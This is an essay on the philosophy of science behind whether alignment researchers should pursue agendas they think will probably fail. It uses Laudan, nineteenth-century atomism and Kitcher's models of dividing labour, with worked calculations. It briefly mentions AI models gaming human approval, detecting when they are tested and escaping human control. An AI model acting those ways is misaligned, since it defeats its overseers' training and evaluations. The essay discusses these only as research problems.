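# When alignment researchers should pursue agendas they think will probably fail

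## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Some alignment researchers expect their own approaches to fail. For example, Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead a research group, the Alignment Research Center, put its chance of reaching its most ambitious goals at about 10%. Someone who takes up work with such odds might be irrational or brave, or she might have compared her options and found that the 10% chance was the best use of her time.

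Her estimate alone is not enough to tell which of these is true, because it leaves out how far her own work would change the odds and what else she could do with the same years. Philosophers of science have studied the general problem for decades, because scientists in many fields put years into ideas they do not believe. Since Larry Laudan's work in the 1970s, many philosophers have distinguished judging a theory true from judging it worth working on.

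### Alignment and its research agendas

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, traces the worry behind alignment research to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they want. Language model developers now work on this largely through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. But human approval is only a stand-in for what people want, and a model under strong pressure to win approval can learn to get it in ways nobody intended. A model can also keep its skills in situations unlike its training but pursue the wrong goal.

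Researchers also disagree about what alignment should achieve. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals called alignment. Under "task reliability", a system is aligned if it does what people want it to do. Under "social judiciousness", a system is misaligned if its use creates or worsens harmful trends in society. "Takeover avoidance" concerns future systems that might pursue their own goals and escape human control. Work on one ideal can set back another. For example, a researcher who wants reliable chatbots will try to stop them from making things up, while one who worries about takeover may object that this makes the systems more competent without making them safer. So an agenda's "chance of success" means little until its proponents say what they hope to achieve.

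A research agenda is a sustained programme of work on one approach to a problem, with its own assumptions and milestones. One example is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that people can get trustworthy work out of systems they do not trust. Its proponents assume that it is easier to argue convincingly for a true claim than for a false one. If they are wrong, skilled work on the details will not rescue the agenda. Other researchers study what computation each piece of a trained network performs, or look for a mathematical account of what an agent is. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (Arb Research, 2025) describes dozens of agendas. It loosely estimates that more than 500 people work on the one closest to ordinary product development, which nudges models by optimising their output.

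Nobody yet knows which of these approaches will work, partly because the systems that matter most do not exist yet. Researchers experiment on today's models and then have to judge what the results imply for much more capable ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) treats such inferences as typical of the field. They are hard to check, and researchers cannot count on repeated trial and correction to remove the errors. Models add to the difficulty when they can tell that someone is testing them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, still lists alignment methods among the research priorities, along with evaluations that keep working when a model detects the test.

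Großmann goes further and argues that alignment has no general solution. Part of his case rests on proofs in computer science that no procedure can decide, for every sufficiently expressive system, whether it has a given alignment property. He acknowledges that these are worst-case results, which leave room for success with restricted systems and narrow targets. A researcher might therefore give almost no chance to finding a guarantee that covers every possible system, but a fair chance to finding a method that works on the systems people build.

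### Credence, acceptance and pursuit

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 that an agenda will succeed would consider a bet on its success fair at nine to one. The claim should be specific and usually include a time limit, since a person may reasonably have quite different credences in "this method will detect a deceptive model" and "this method will detect a deceptive model within three years."

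Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true because of the evidence for it. Pursuing a theory or approach means developing, applying and testing it, which doesn't require believing it. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) take their notion of acceptance from Laudan and base their notion of pursuit on a description by the philosopher Peter Achinstein. His description includes activities such as stating a hypothesis precisely, applying it to new areas and testing what follows from it, but not taking a position on whether the hypothesis is true or even probable.

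People can pursue a possibility without accepting it. Suppose you have lost your keys and think there is a 60% chance that they are at the office, an hour away, and a 10% chance that they are in the coat in the hall. You check the coat first because it is nearby, even though you would say "the office" if someone asked where the keys were. Checking the coat is pursuit, while telling your family to stop looking because the keys are at the office would be acceptance.

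Accepting a theory and pursuing it are judged by different standards. A loose analogy is a poor reason to accept a theory but can be a good reason to spend a month working on it. A field can sensibly pursue two incompatible theories, even though they cannot both be true. Duerr and Fischer even mention cases where credence is practically zero. In their example, physicists study the Ising model, a drastically simplified picture of magnetism, for what they can learn from it, although they know it is false as a description of real magnets. Evidence is still one of several considerations in deciding what to pursue, since an early success is a fair reason to do more work on an idea. Philosophers have proposed various criteria for weighing the others.

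### What joining an agenda is worth

Duerr and Fischer take their own approach from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who observed that hypotheses arrive in a flood while testing each one costs time, energy and money. They conclude that choosing what to pursue resembles investing under uncertainty: one weighs what a project might yield, and how likely it is to do so, against what it costs. For one person deciding whether to join an agenda, the calculation comes down to this:

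**V = Δp × W − A**

Here Δp is how much her work raises the agenda's chance of success, W is the value of success in the circumstances where the agenda succeeds, and A is the value her best alternative would yield. A accounts for the other work she gives up by joining, which is usually her largest loss.

An invented example shows how an agenda with a 10% chance of success can be a better choice than one with a 60% chance. In this example, a success that nothing else could have replaced is worth 100 units. The established agenda has the 60% chance and hundreds of workers. In about half of the cases where it succeeds, some other method would have worked anyway, so its success is worth only 50 units on average. The young agenda has the 10% chance and a handful of workers, and it would succeed mostly where everything else had failed.

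| | Established agenda | Young agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without her | 59.8% | 9.5% |
| Chance of success with her | 60% | 10% |
| Rise due to her work (Δp) | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Value of success (W) | 50 | 100 |
| Her contribution (Δp × W) | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Her alternative to joining one agenda is joining the other, so joining the young one is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and joining the established one is worth −0.4. If she had multiplied each agenda's chance of success by its value, she would have got 30 for the established agenda and 10 for the young one, and chosen the established one. But those figures measure what the world would lose if an entire agenda vanished, and her decision moves only one person.

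The result can easily flip. If thirty capable people were already working on the young agenda, its chance of success might be 9.95% without her and 10% with her. She would then add only 0.05 percentage points by joining it, so she should join the established agenda, even though her credence in the young one is still 10%. Her credence also limits how much she can contribute, because she cannot add more to an agenda's chance of success than its total chance with her. At a credence of one in 2,000, she could add at most 0.05 percentage points, however talented she is and however few colleagues she has.

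The weak point of the calculation is Δp. In the example, the young agenda is the better choice if she adds more than a tenth of a percentage point to its chances. Nobody can measure a quantity that small, so a researcher who is fond of her agenda can always find a figure that justifies staying. Duerr and Fischer themselves think that weighing the benefits and costs of ideas is seldom a numerical calculation, and they expect competent judges to disagree. The formula is more useful for locating a disagreement than for ending it. For example, two people who share a credence of 10% can still differ over how much one more worker would help or what else might save the situation.

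It also leaves out the value of failures, which are sometimes useful. Physicists expected to learn a great deal from the search for the Higgs boson, a particle their theory predicted, whether they found it or ruled it out. Work on an idea that fails can also produce measuring techniques and methods of calculation that others use. When such benefits are large, a researcher should include them in her calculation, and an agenda with little chance of success may still be the better choice.

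### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about agendas that are unlikely to succeed often go wrong because people are answering different questions. One person may be asking whether anyone should work on the agenda, another whether to work on it themselves, and a third how many people should work on it. A critic may be right that an agenda will probably fail without having shown whether the field should keep three people on it.

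Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, separate the first two questions. On their proposal, Y is rational in pursuing a theory X exactly when this work serves certain goals, Z. Y can be a scientific community, in which case the scheme yields a judgement about what would benefit the field, or one scientist, in which case it yields advice about what she should do, which depends partly on her skills, career and ethical commitments. Their example is Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, which some earth scientists in the 1910s and 1920s thought was not even worth pursuing. Whether Wegener had good reasons to spend his own time on drift is a separate question from whether geologists as a community had good reasons to want somebody to. A geologist busy with a rival theory could have agreed that the community had such reasons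 without changing what she worked on.

It is harder than it looks to judge from an agenda's record whether it deserves anyone's time. General relativity stagnated from about 1925 to 1955 and then revived, and Duerr and Fischer use this case to point out that slow progress may only show how few people are working on something.

The distinction between community and individual also answers a worry raised by Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science. He argued that science needs reasonable people to disagree, since a shared rule for choosing theories would lead everyone to the same one. Šešelja and colleagues reply that scientists can agree that two theories both deserve work and then take one each. One scientist's "I should work on this theory" does not contradict another's "I should work on that one". An alignment researcher can therefore pursue an agenda she thinks will probably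 fail while agreeing with her colleagues about every agenda's chances of success.

How many people should work on an agenda depends on the whole mix of agendas, so ranking them one at a time is not enough to decide it. Šešelja and colleagues imagine a research centre choosing among theories. One of the most promising would use up the entire budget. For the same money, the centre could support a cheaper theory of comparable promise and another that is somewhat less promising. The pair may be the better purchase, even though one of the two would lose to the expensive theory in a direct comparison. When the resource is people instead of money, the choice depends on marginal value, which is how much one more worker adds to the community's chance of success, given what everyone else is doing. A rule for splitting a community between two methods has to account for how quickly each method's prospects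 improve as people join.

### What simulations of science can show

What other researchers work on changes as results come in and people switch agendas. These interactions are often too complex for equations, so philosophers study them with agent-based models, in which many simple simulated researchers follow rules and the modeller observes how the group fares. The technique came from the social sciences. In the best-known early example, Thomas Schelling showed in 1971 that simulated residents with only weak preferences about their neighbours' skin colour could produce a segregated city.

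In a typical model of science, each simulated researcher starts with credences about two rival methods and a rule for choosing between them, such as always using the one that currently looks better. In each round, the researchers try their chosen methods, get results that depend partly on luck, share them with some colleagues and revise their credences. The modeller runs the simulation many times, changes one feature, such as how many colleagues each researcher hears from, and compares how often the group settles on the better method.

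Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, argues that such a highly simplified model, when first proposed, supports only a claim of the form "it is possible that this happens because of that", under conditions nobody has yet identified. To support a stronger claim, modellers must vary its parameters and simplifying assumptions to find out when the result holds. They must also compare the model with real research communities, including their size, who talks to whom, and how scientists choose their projects.

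The first kind of work can overturn a famous result on its own. Lu Hong and Scott Page reported in 2004 that groups with diverse ways of solving problems outperformed groups of the best individual problem-solvers. Later modellers found that this result did not hold once they made the assumptions about expertise more realistic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023).

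Not everyone thinks a model needs testing against data. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Kevin Zollman compare these simulations to thought experiments, which can establish that a situation is possible, or expose a bad inference, without measuring anything. That seems right for a model meant to refute a general claim, such as the claim that more communication always helps. But a funder who wanted to use a simulation to decide how many people to put on a 10% agenda would first need evidence that its simulated researchers learn, communicate and change direction roughly as alignment researchers do.

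## Chemists who worked with atoms without accepting them

Chemists spent most of the nineteenth century developing an atomic theory that many of them would not accept. In 1808 the English chemist John Dalton proposed that each element consists of atoms of equal weight, and that the smallest part of a compound is a fixed combination of them. It follows that a compound always contains its elements in the same proportions by weight, which chemists had recently confirmed in the laboratory. They could also use these proportions to compare the weights of atoms. Water contains about eight grams of oxygen for each gram of hydrogen, so an oxygen atom weighs about eight times as much as a hydrogen atom if they combine one to one, and about sixteen times as much if each oxygen atom combines with two hydrogens. Earlier atomists had no such way to connect atoms to measurements. According to the Stanford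 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century*, many eighteenth-century chemists believed in atoms, but the belief contributed nothing to their laboratory work.

Nobody could see Dalton's atoms, and leading chemists such as Humphry Davy doubted them. Many used the theory anyway because it was convenient. As the Science History Institute points out, it is easier to say that one atom of hydrogen joins one atom of chlorine than that 1 gram of hydrogen reacts with 35.45 grams of chlorine.

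### What Frankland used and what he withheld

The English chemist Edward Frankland used atoms to explain his findings, not just as a convenient way of speaking. While studying compounds of metals with organic groups, he noticed that each metal seemed to have a maximum combining capacity. In a passage that Merz (1906) quotes, he wrote that atoms of zinc, tin and other elements "had only room, so to speak" for a definite number of other atoms. He presented the idea to the Royal Society in 1852, and Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* credits it with bringing a great deal of order to chemistry. Chemists now call this combining capacity valence. Oxygen has a valence of two because it combines with two hydrogen atoms, and carbon has a valence of four.

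Frankland still did not accept the theory. Whitt (1990), in *Theory Pursuit*, quotes him as saying that he did not want to be considered a "blind believer" in atoms. He said he could not accept the theory "as true", but he had used it "as a useful ladder" and would continue to do so. Whitt thinks many of his colleagues had made the same decision.

In a chapter of Giunta's *Atoms in Chemistry* (2010), the historian William Brock distinguishes chemical atomism from physical atomism. A chemical atom is a unit for calculation, the smallest share of an element that enters into chemical combination, while a physical atom is a real particle. Most chemists worked with chemical atoms and did not much care whether physical atoms existed, or whether the two would turn out to be the same.

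Frankland's daily work did not depend on the existence of atoms, which he doubted. If matter had turned out to be continuous, zinc would still have had a fixed combining capacity. He also had good reason to expect further results, unlike an alignment researcher who expects her agenda to fail. His example is strong evidence that people can do good work on a theory without believing it, but much weaker evidence for working on something that will probably deliver nothing.

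Some chemists did want their colleagues to stop using atoms. In 1866 Benjamin Brodie, the professor of chemistry at Oxford, argued that chemistry should rest on observable facts and that talk of atomic weights was absurd. He complained that students were learning from coloured billiard balls on sticks, and offered instead a "calculus of chemical operations" that used Greek letters for reactions. London's Chemical Society debated atoms in 1867 and in 1869, after its president, Alexander Williamson, had made the case for them. Knight, in *Chemical Molecular Theories*, judges that the atomists came off worse. Chemists still went on using atoms, and Brodie died in 1880 without persuading them to stop.

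Wilhelm Ostwald, a founder of physical chemistry, renewed the case against atoms in the 1890s, arguing that energy was more fundamental than matter and that chemistry could do without them. He accepted atoms after the French physicist Jean Perrin used Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, to show indirectly that atoms and molecules exist. Ostwald announced his change of mind in a textbook preface in 1909, a century after Dalton's proposal.

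### Laudan's rule and the atomic record

Larry Laudan's 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems* gave philosophers a way to describe what such chemists were doing. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend had asked how it could ever be rational to work with a new theory if scientists should accept only well-tested ones, since a new theory is bound to have passed fewer tests than its established rivals. Laudan answered that acceptance and pursuit have separate standards, which Fischer (2025) sets out in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*. Scientists should accept the theory that has solved more problems, weighted by importance, than any competitor. But it is always rational to pursue a research tradition (a family of theories with shared assumptions and methods) if it is making faster progress than its rivals.

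Suppose an old research tradition has solved forty problems, but only one in the past decade, while a young tradition has solved eight, all in the past decade. If the problems matter equally, scientists should accept the old tradition but can rationally pursue the young one. Laudan added that the same scientist may work in both.

Laudan's rule fits Frankland's situation well. By 1869 chemists were using atoms and valence to work out how the parts of organic molecules are connected, and no rival could match that. But the rule would not have supported Dalton's work on atoms. Atomism had contributed almost nothing to experimental chemistry before him, so a chemist in 1800 who went by recent progress would have left atoms alone. The rule justifies joining a programme only once someone else has made it work, which is a serious gap because Laudan designed it to explain how new theories get started.

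It could also have misled people later on. In the 1880s the Dutch chemist Jacobus van 't Hoff assessed the kinetic theory, which explains the behaviour of gases by the motion of their molecules. By Whitt's account, he judged that it barely yielded the 4% interest then current and so was not worth pursuing. Van 't Hoff did not object to atoms as such, and had become famous for explaining the properties of molecules by the arrangement of their atoms in space. His estimate of the theory's recent returns may have been fair. But physics would have lost a great deal if everyone had followed his advice. *Transforming Atomic Chemistry into an Experimental Science* describes the kinetic theory as the first atomic theory to gain significant empirical support. The same difficulty arises with general relativity, which made slow progress for thirty years.

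Laudan's rule also requires people to agree on which problems matter. Fischer objects that it gives no way to measure a rate of progress or to weigh one problem against another, so it hardly helps anyone choose between new theories. Ostwald cared about why reactions happen, and there thermodynamics looked more promising than atoms. Organic chemists cared about structure, where energetics, Ostwald's programme, was no help. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, finds this pattern in astronomy, geology and biology. Scientists who appear to disagree about which theory is more successful often disagree about which questions matter most, or about which theory will be better in the long run.

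### Criteria that look ahead

Later philosophers tried to judge an idea by its potential. Whitt proposed in 1992 that an idea deserves pursuit if it opens up new empirical work ("empirically fertile") and its concepts hold together well enough to build on ("conceptually viable"). She emphasized a theory's analogies and experimental strategies, which direct scientists to problems they can tackle next. Dalton's theory does well here from the start, since it gave chemists measurements to make with their balances.

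Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer argued in 2014 that scientists should look for potential coherence. An idea is potentially coherent if, with more work, it could become consistent, explain a lot and have many inferential links among its claims. They also want it to have a programme that shows researchers how to proceed despite its present anomalies. Their main reason for pursuing such ideas, as *What Should We Do in Science?* explains, is that any accepted theory may run into a crisis, and a field that has developed alternatives will have them ready. This gives a community a reason to support a rival theory even while nearly everyone expects the accepted one to survive.

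Duerr and Fischer find potential coherence too narrow, because it has no place for deliberately false models such as the Ising model. Their own cost-benefit account counts as benefits the virtues an idea may come to have, such as accuracy, explanatory power or the ability to unify separate phenomena. Simple, familiar ideas usually take fewer resources to pursue. The people weighing costs and benefits must know the science and be impartial, so someone who values simplicity when it favours her own theory must value it elsewhere too. Their weights must also give sensible results in well-understood cases.

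Brodie's calculus shows why the assessment should include the time and effort an approach requires. It relied on a form of algebra that most chemists could not follow, though Williamson, who had studied higher mathematics in Paris, could. August Kekulé, one of the founders of structural chemistry, pointed out that changing the calculus's initial assumptions changed its results. The calculus implied that chlorine might be a compound containing hydrogen. Brodie also failed to find a simple way to distinguish isomers (substances made of the same elements in the same proportions but with different properties), which organic chemists were trying to understand. Chemists could reject the calculus without any opinion on whether atoms exist, because learning it would have taken them years and left them worse equipped, while atomic formulae were easy to use and already worked.

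Potential coherence would probably have favoured atoms as well, so the atomic case does not show which criterion is better. The cost-benefit account seems the most useful for an individual's decision because it includes what she would give up to do the work, but it requires a good deal of judgement about the weights.

### Projects that pay either way

Sometimes a researcher's credence matters very little to the assessment. A no-lose project is one that will teach scientists a lot whether the answer is yes or no. If p is the chance that the answer is yes, G₁ what scientists gain from a yes, G₀ what they gain from a no, and d the chance that the project settles the question at all, then:

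**Expected gain = d × [p × G₁ + (1 − p) × G₀]**

A project that is certain to settle its question might be worth 100 units if the answer is yes and 80 if it is no. Its expected gain is 82 for a researcher who gives yes a probability of 0.1 and 92 for one who gives it 0.6, so their large disagreement about the answer hardly affects the decision. If a no were worth only 5 units, the expected gains would be 14.5 and 62, and the disagreement would matter a great deal.

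The search for the Higgs boson was a no-lose project, and Fischer reports that some physicists thought ruling the particle out would have been the more interesting result. Nineteenth-century chemistry had smaller projects of this kind. William Prout had suggested that the atomic weights of all elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Careful measurements eventually ruled this out, most famously for chlorine, but a chemist who tested it got a more accurate atomic weight either way. Prout's related idea, that hydrogen is a constituent of the other elements, survived these results, and J. J. Thomson invoked Prout in 1897 when he suggested that atoms consist of the particles now called electrons.

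Researchers can easily convince themselves that a project is no-lose. Fischer's definition requires the outcome to settle the question, which is the d in the formula. If the project in the example has only a one-in-four chance of settling it, its expected gain at a credence of 0.1 falls from 82 to 20.5. An agenda that peters out after five years may not show whether the approach was wrong or needed another five years.

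### Whether such criteria rule anything out

A sceptic will say that criteria like these exclude nothing, because almost any idea has some potential and a determined defender can usually find a virtue it might one day display. *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning* (Nyrup, 2017) discusses the general form of this worry, that no interesting norms govern what scientists pursue. Nyrup's reply rests on Peirce's point that testing ideas takes time and resources. Only a small share of the ideas with potential are the best use of a researcher's next three years.

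The philosopher Jamie Shaw raised a deeper problem in 2022, arguing from Feyerabend's work that the criteria are too strict. Scientists who apply them judge a new idea by what they already accept, but some of the best ideas in history, such as Galileo's, clashed with what people accepted at the time. The research may also overturn the beliefs used to judge it. Brodie condemned atoms for lack of physical evidence, and forty years later Perrin found such evidence by a route that nobody had foreseen in 1866. If scientists can tell only in retrospect what was worth pursuing, they have no grounds for ruling anything out in advance, and the sceptic's permissive conclusion follows after all.

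*What Should We Do in Science?* offers a partial answer. People can often judge whether a project will settle a question without knowing what the answer will be. For example, they can see that certain experiments have a good chance of showing whether fusion power will be commercially useful, without knowing whether it will be. Shaw also accepts that scientists can predict the future of their field with some success in certain contexts.

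Chemists' treatment of Brodie supports a similarly modest view. They ruled out his system for reasons that still look good, but they had a worked-out system to judge and argued about it for some eighteen months. Criteria for pursuit seem to work better on ideas that have already been developed a little than on new proposals. This suggests giving many ideas a small amount of work and being much stricter about which ones get more.

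### Defending a theory one does not believe

Frankland used atoms without campaigning for them. Many researchers also defend their theory in public, and critics may think it dishonest to do this without believing the theory. The philosopher Will Fleisher uses the term "endorsement" for a committed advocate's attitude, and he argues that it can be rational without belief. Endorsement can help the research community, because a theory gets a fairer trial if somebody is trying hard to make it work, and a field learns more when each of several rival theories has such an advocate. Duerr and Fischer borrow Fleisher's related distinction between reasons to pursue an idea that come from its own promise and reasons that are social.

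Suppose an alignment researcher who gives her agenda a 10% chance of success tells a workshop that her method can handle a certain objection, and argues the point as well as she can. Fleisher thinks that claims like this, made in the course of research, express endorsement and need not express belief. Her colleagues understand that, and they are there to argue back. A funder or a government official may not understand it and may want to know what will happen, so she should tell them the 10%. She should also tell everyone about the results that went against her, since an advocate helps the field only if other people can judge her case. Frankland behaved well by this standard, because he used atoms in his work and told his colleagues plainly that he did not accept them.

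The practical objection to endorsement is that researchers do worse work when they only half believe in it. A researcher who expects to fail may give up at the first serious obstacle, when another month of work would have got her past it. Thomas Kuhn thought scientists who take up a new theory early must often do so "in defiance of the evidence", which sounds more like faith than calculation.

The chemists give this objection only limited support. Ostwald denied that atoms existed, but he standardised the mole, the chemist's unit for amounts of a substance, and helped to settle the scale of atomic weights. His disbelief also led him to put years into energetics, which could not explain valence or the periodic law. Frankland looks like a better counterexample, but he proposed his hypothesis about combining capacity in 1852, many years before the debates about Brodie's calculus, and he may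 have had fewer doubts then. Conviction can also hold a chemist back, as Brodie showed by persisting with his calculus until he died. The doubters were probably helped most by the results they kept getting from atomic formulae. A researcher whose agenda has produced little so far has no such encouragement, so the objection applies more strongly to her.

### String theory and the slide from promise to belief

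Endorsement can also turn into belief without any new evidence. Physicists and philosophers have argued for years over whether this has happened with string theory, which describes the basic constituents of matter as tiny vibrating strings. The theory might unite gravity with the other forces, as physicists have long wanted, but testing it directly would require energies far higher than any existing particle accelerator can reach. String theorists nevertheless formed one of the largest communities in theoretical physics, and many expressed strong trust in the theory.

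Richard Dawid, a physicist turned philosopher, argued in 2013 that string theorists had moved towards a new way of assessing theories that gives weight to considerations other than experiment, and that philosophers should recognise it as legitimate. The physicist Lee Smolin blamed groupthink and career incentives for string theory's dominance. Cabrera, in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, replies that both sides have confused reasons for pursuing a theory with reasons for believing it. The prospect of unifying the forces is a good reason to work on string theory, and physicists can do so without changing or violating the scientific method. Cabrera thinks Dawid's arguments for the theory work better as reasons to pursue it than as reasons to believe it.

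This seems right about the arguments, but it does not excuse the physicists' confidence. According to Dawid, most string theorists believe the theory's own quality justifies calling it an important step towards a deeper understanding of nature. If so, some of them have treated promise as confirmation, and Cabrera's distinction justifies their work on the theory but not their trust in it. The distinction also does not answer the part of Smolin's complaint about physicists neglecting the alternatives, because a theory can deserve pursuit without deserving so large a share of the people who might work on something else.

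## How a community should split between two methods

Researchers who agree that a theory deserves work still have to decide how many of them should work on it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher introduced this problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) with a story about chemists who all want to know the structure of a "very important molecule". They can analyse X-ray photographs of its crystals, or they can guess at structures and build models of them. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use them. But only model-building could have found this molecule's structure, so the chemists "are still working on the problem".

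The chemists judged the odds correctly, but they all acted on the same judgement. Kitcher did not think Laudan's distinction between believing a theory and pursuing it was enough to solve this problem. A chemist who wants true beliefs seems to have reason to pursue the likelier theory as well as believe it, since work on a false theory tends to lead to more false beliefs. Pursuing the less likely theory starts to look reasonable only when she considers what her colleagues are doing.

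### Finding the best split

Kitcher's model has N workers and two methods for solving one problem. Call the method with better prospects the favourite and the other the long shot. If n people work on the favourite, the remaining m = N − n work on the long shot. The favourite then has a chance p₁(n) of delivering an answer, and the long shot has a chance p₂(m). Each chance is zero when nobody works on the method, rises with every worker who joins, and approaches a ceiling that no amount of labour can lift it above. The simplest functions he considers are:

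**p₁(n) = c₁(1 − e^(−kn))** and **p₂(m) = c₂(1 − e^(−km))**

Here c₁ and c₂ are the ceilings, and k measures how quickly a method responds to labour. Returns diminish because each additional worker closes the same fraction of the remaining gap below the ceiling. When k is 0.05, that fraction is about 5%, and every fourteen workers halve the gap.

Suppose for now that the two methods never both succeed, so that the community's chance of an answer is p₁(n) + p₂(m). If one more worker would add more to the long shot than to the favourite, the community gains by moving somebody across, and the same holds in reverse. At the best split, therefore, the two marginal values are equal. They are the slopes of the two curves, so:

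c₁k e^(−kn) = c₂k e^(−k(N − n))

Cancelling k, taking logarithms and solving for n gives:

**n = (kN + ln c₁ − ln c₂) / 2k**

If the result is larger than N, everyone should work on the favourite.

With 100 workers, ceilings of 60% and 10%, and k = 0.05, the logarithms of the ceilings differ by ln 6, or about 1.79, so n = (5 + 1.79) / 0.1 = 67.9. The best split is about 68 workers on the favourite and 32 on the long shot. This gives the favourite a 58.0% chance of success and the long shot an 8.0% chance, for a total of 66.0%. One more worker on either method would add about a tenth of a percentage point to its chance. With all 100 workers on the favourite, the total is only 59.6%.

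Sensible people can easily end up at that lower figure. A worker who asks which method she could make work alone will compare 2.9% with 0.5% and join the favourite. She will also join it if she asks which team would be more likely to succeed with her in it, because she will then compare 59.6% with 0.5%. Yet the hundredth person on the favourite raises its chance of success by only 0.02 percentage points, while the first person on the long shot would raise that method's chance by 0.49 points, more than twenty times as much. The first ten people to move would raise the total to 63.3% and achieve over half of the possible gain.

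Kitcher notes that the conflict disappears if we define a rational scientist as one who chooses whatever is best for the community's chances. He prefers to call this altruism, because it requires more of her than following the evidence. But the definition may closely match the aims of an alignment researcher who mainly wants the problem solved.

### Methods that succeed in the same cases

The assumption that the methods never both succeed favors the long shot. Kitcher made it to simplify the algebra and expected similar results without it, but it changes the numbers in the worked example considerably.

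If the successes are independent, some of the long shot's successes come when the favourite has already delivered an answer. The community's chance of at least one success is now p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, and a worker's contribution counts only in the cases where the other method fails. The condition for the best split becomes:

p₁′(n) × (1 − p₂(m)) = p₂′(m) × (1 − p₁(n))

The primes stand for slopes. With the functions above, this simplifies to the earlier formula with each ceiling c replaced by its odds, c/(1 − c). The odds are 1.5 for the favourite and one ninth for the long shot, a ratio of 13.5, so n = (5 + ln 13.5) / 0.1 = 76.0.

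At the other extreme, the long shot might succeed only when the favourite does too. People working on the long shot then add nothing, so everyone should work on the favourite.

| Relation between successes | Best split | Chance of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| The methods never both succeed | 68 to 32 | 66.0% |
| Successes are independent | 76 to 24 | 61.5% |
| The long shot succeeds only when the favourite does | 100 to 0 | 59.6% |

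The long shot has a 10% ceiling in every row, but the best number of workers to put on it is 32, 24 or none, depending on the row. So someone who defends an unlikely agenda has to give its odds and also explain why it might work when the others have failed, which is hard to establish for real alignment methods. A community that guessed wrong and put 32 people on a long shot of the third kind would have a 58.0% chance of an answer, lower than if it had not diversified.

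Kitcher also gives a version for two incompatible theories, one of which is true. If everyone works on the likelier theory and it is true, the community gains u₁, and if it is false, the community loses the same amount. If enough people work on each theory to give both a proper trial, the true one overcomes its problems with probability p, and the community gains a smaller amount u₂, because fewer people were developing the theory that won. With credences q₁ and q₂ in the two theories, dividing the labour is better when:

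**p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁**

Suppose p is 0.8. If the credences are 55% and 45%, dividing is better whenever u₂ is more than an eighth of u₁. If they are 90% and 10%, u₂ would have to be larger than u₁, which the model rules out, so nobody should work on the unlikely theory. Kitcher had closely matched theories in mind, and the inequality is a poor guide when one theory is much more likely than the other, because it applies the same penalty for dividing the labour however small the minority is. A real field loses little if three people out of a hundred work on the unlikely theory.

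### Sharing the credit equally

Kitcher's most provocative suggestion was that selfish scientists might spread themselves better than high-minded ones. Suppose they care only about a prize for solving the problem, and that everyone working on the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A scientist's chance of the prize is then her method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. She will leave the favourite for the long shot if:

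**p₂(m + 1) / (m + 1) > p₁(n) / n**

As more people join the more promising method, each person's share falls, so at some point a worker does better by switching to the other. Kitcher shows that if adding workers raises each method's chance of success quickly enough, the community settles near the point where the numbers of workers are in the same ratio as the methods' ceilings, the highest chances of success they can reach. With ceilings of 60% and 10%, the split would be about 86 to 14.

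But in the worked example, nobody has reason to leave the favourite. With all 100 people working on it, each has a 0.596% chance of the prize, and anyone who switched to the long shot alone would have 0.488%. Even if a benevolent planner started the community at 68 to 32, people would move back, because each worker's chance would be 0.85% on the favourite and only 0.25% on the long shot. Kitcher's 86-to-14 result requires fourteen people to be enough to bring the long shot close to its maximum chance of success, and with k at 0.05 they bring it only about halfway. The example falls only slightly short, since with 123 workers instead of 100, someone would gain by leaving the favourite.

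Equal credit goes wrong here because it rewards people for their group's average contribution instead of what they add. The hundredth worker on the favoured method contributes 0.02 percentage points and receives a share of the credit thirty times as large.

Some methods need a critical mass of workers. Kitcher considers curves that rise slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off. Suppose the long shot has such a curve and reaches its 10% ceiling with ten workers. One person who switched to it alone would have a 0.28% chance of the prize, compared with 0.6% if she stayed with the other method. Ten people who switched together would have a 1% chance each. Kitcher concludes that some autocracy can help a field, because a laboratory director who changes direction takes her students with her. Such curves can also mislead a planner who compares marginal values, because the first worker on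 a neglected method may add almost nothing even when the first ten would add a lot.

### Rewarding only the first discoverer

Scientists usually get credit under the priority rule, which gives it to the first person to make a discovery and leaves little or none for a rival who was a week behind. The philosopher Michael Strevens defended the rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) as a way of spreading researchers across projects so that society benefits as much as possible.

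He compared it with a scheme he called Marge, which pays each scientist according to how much she raises her own project's chance of success. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) describes the scheme in detail. In the worked example, the hundredth worker on the favourite could expect 0.02% of the prize by staying and 0.49% by moving to the long shot. People therefore move until an extra worker would add as much to one project's chance of success as to the other's, which happens at a split of 68 to 32.

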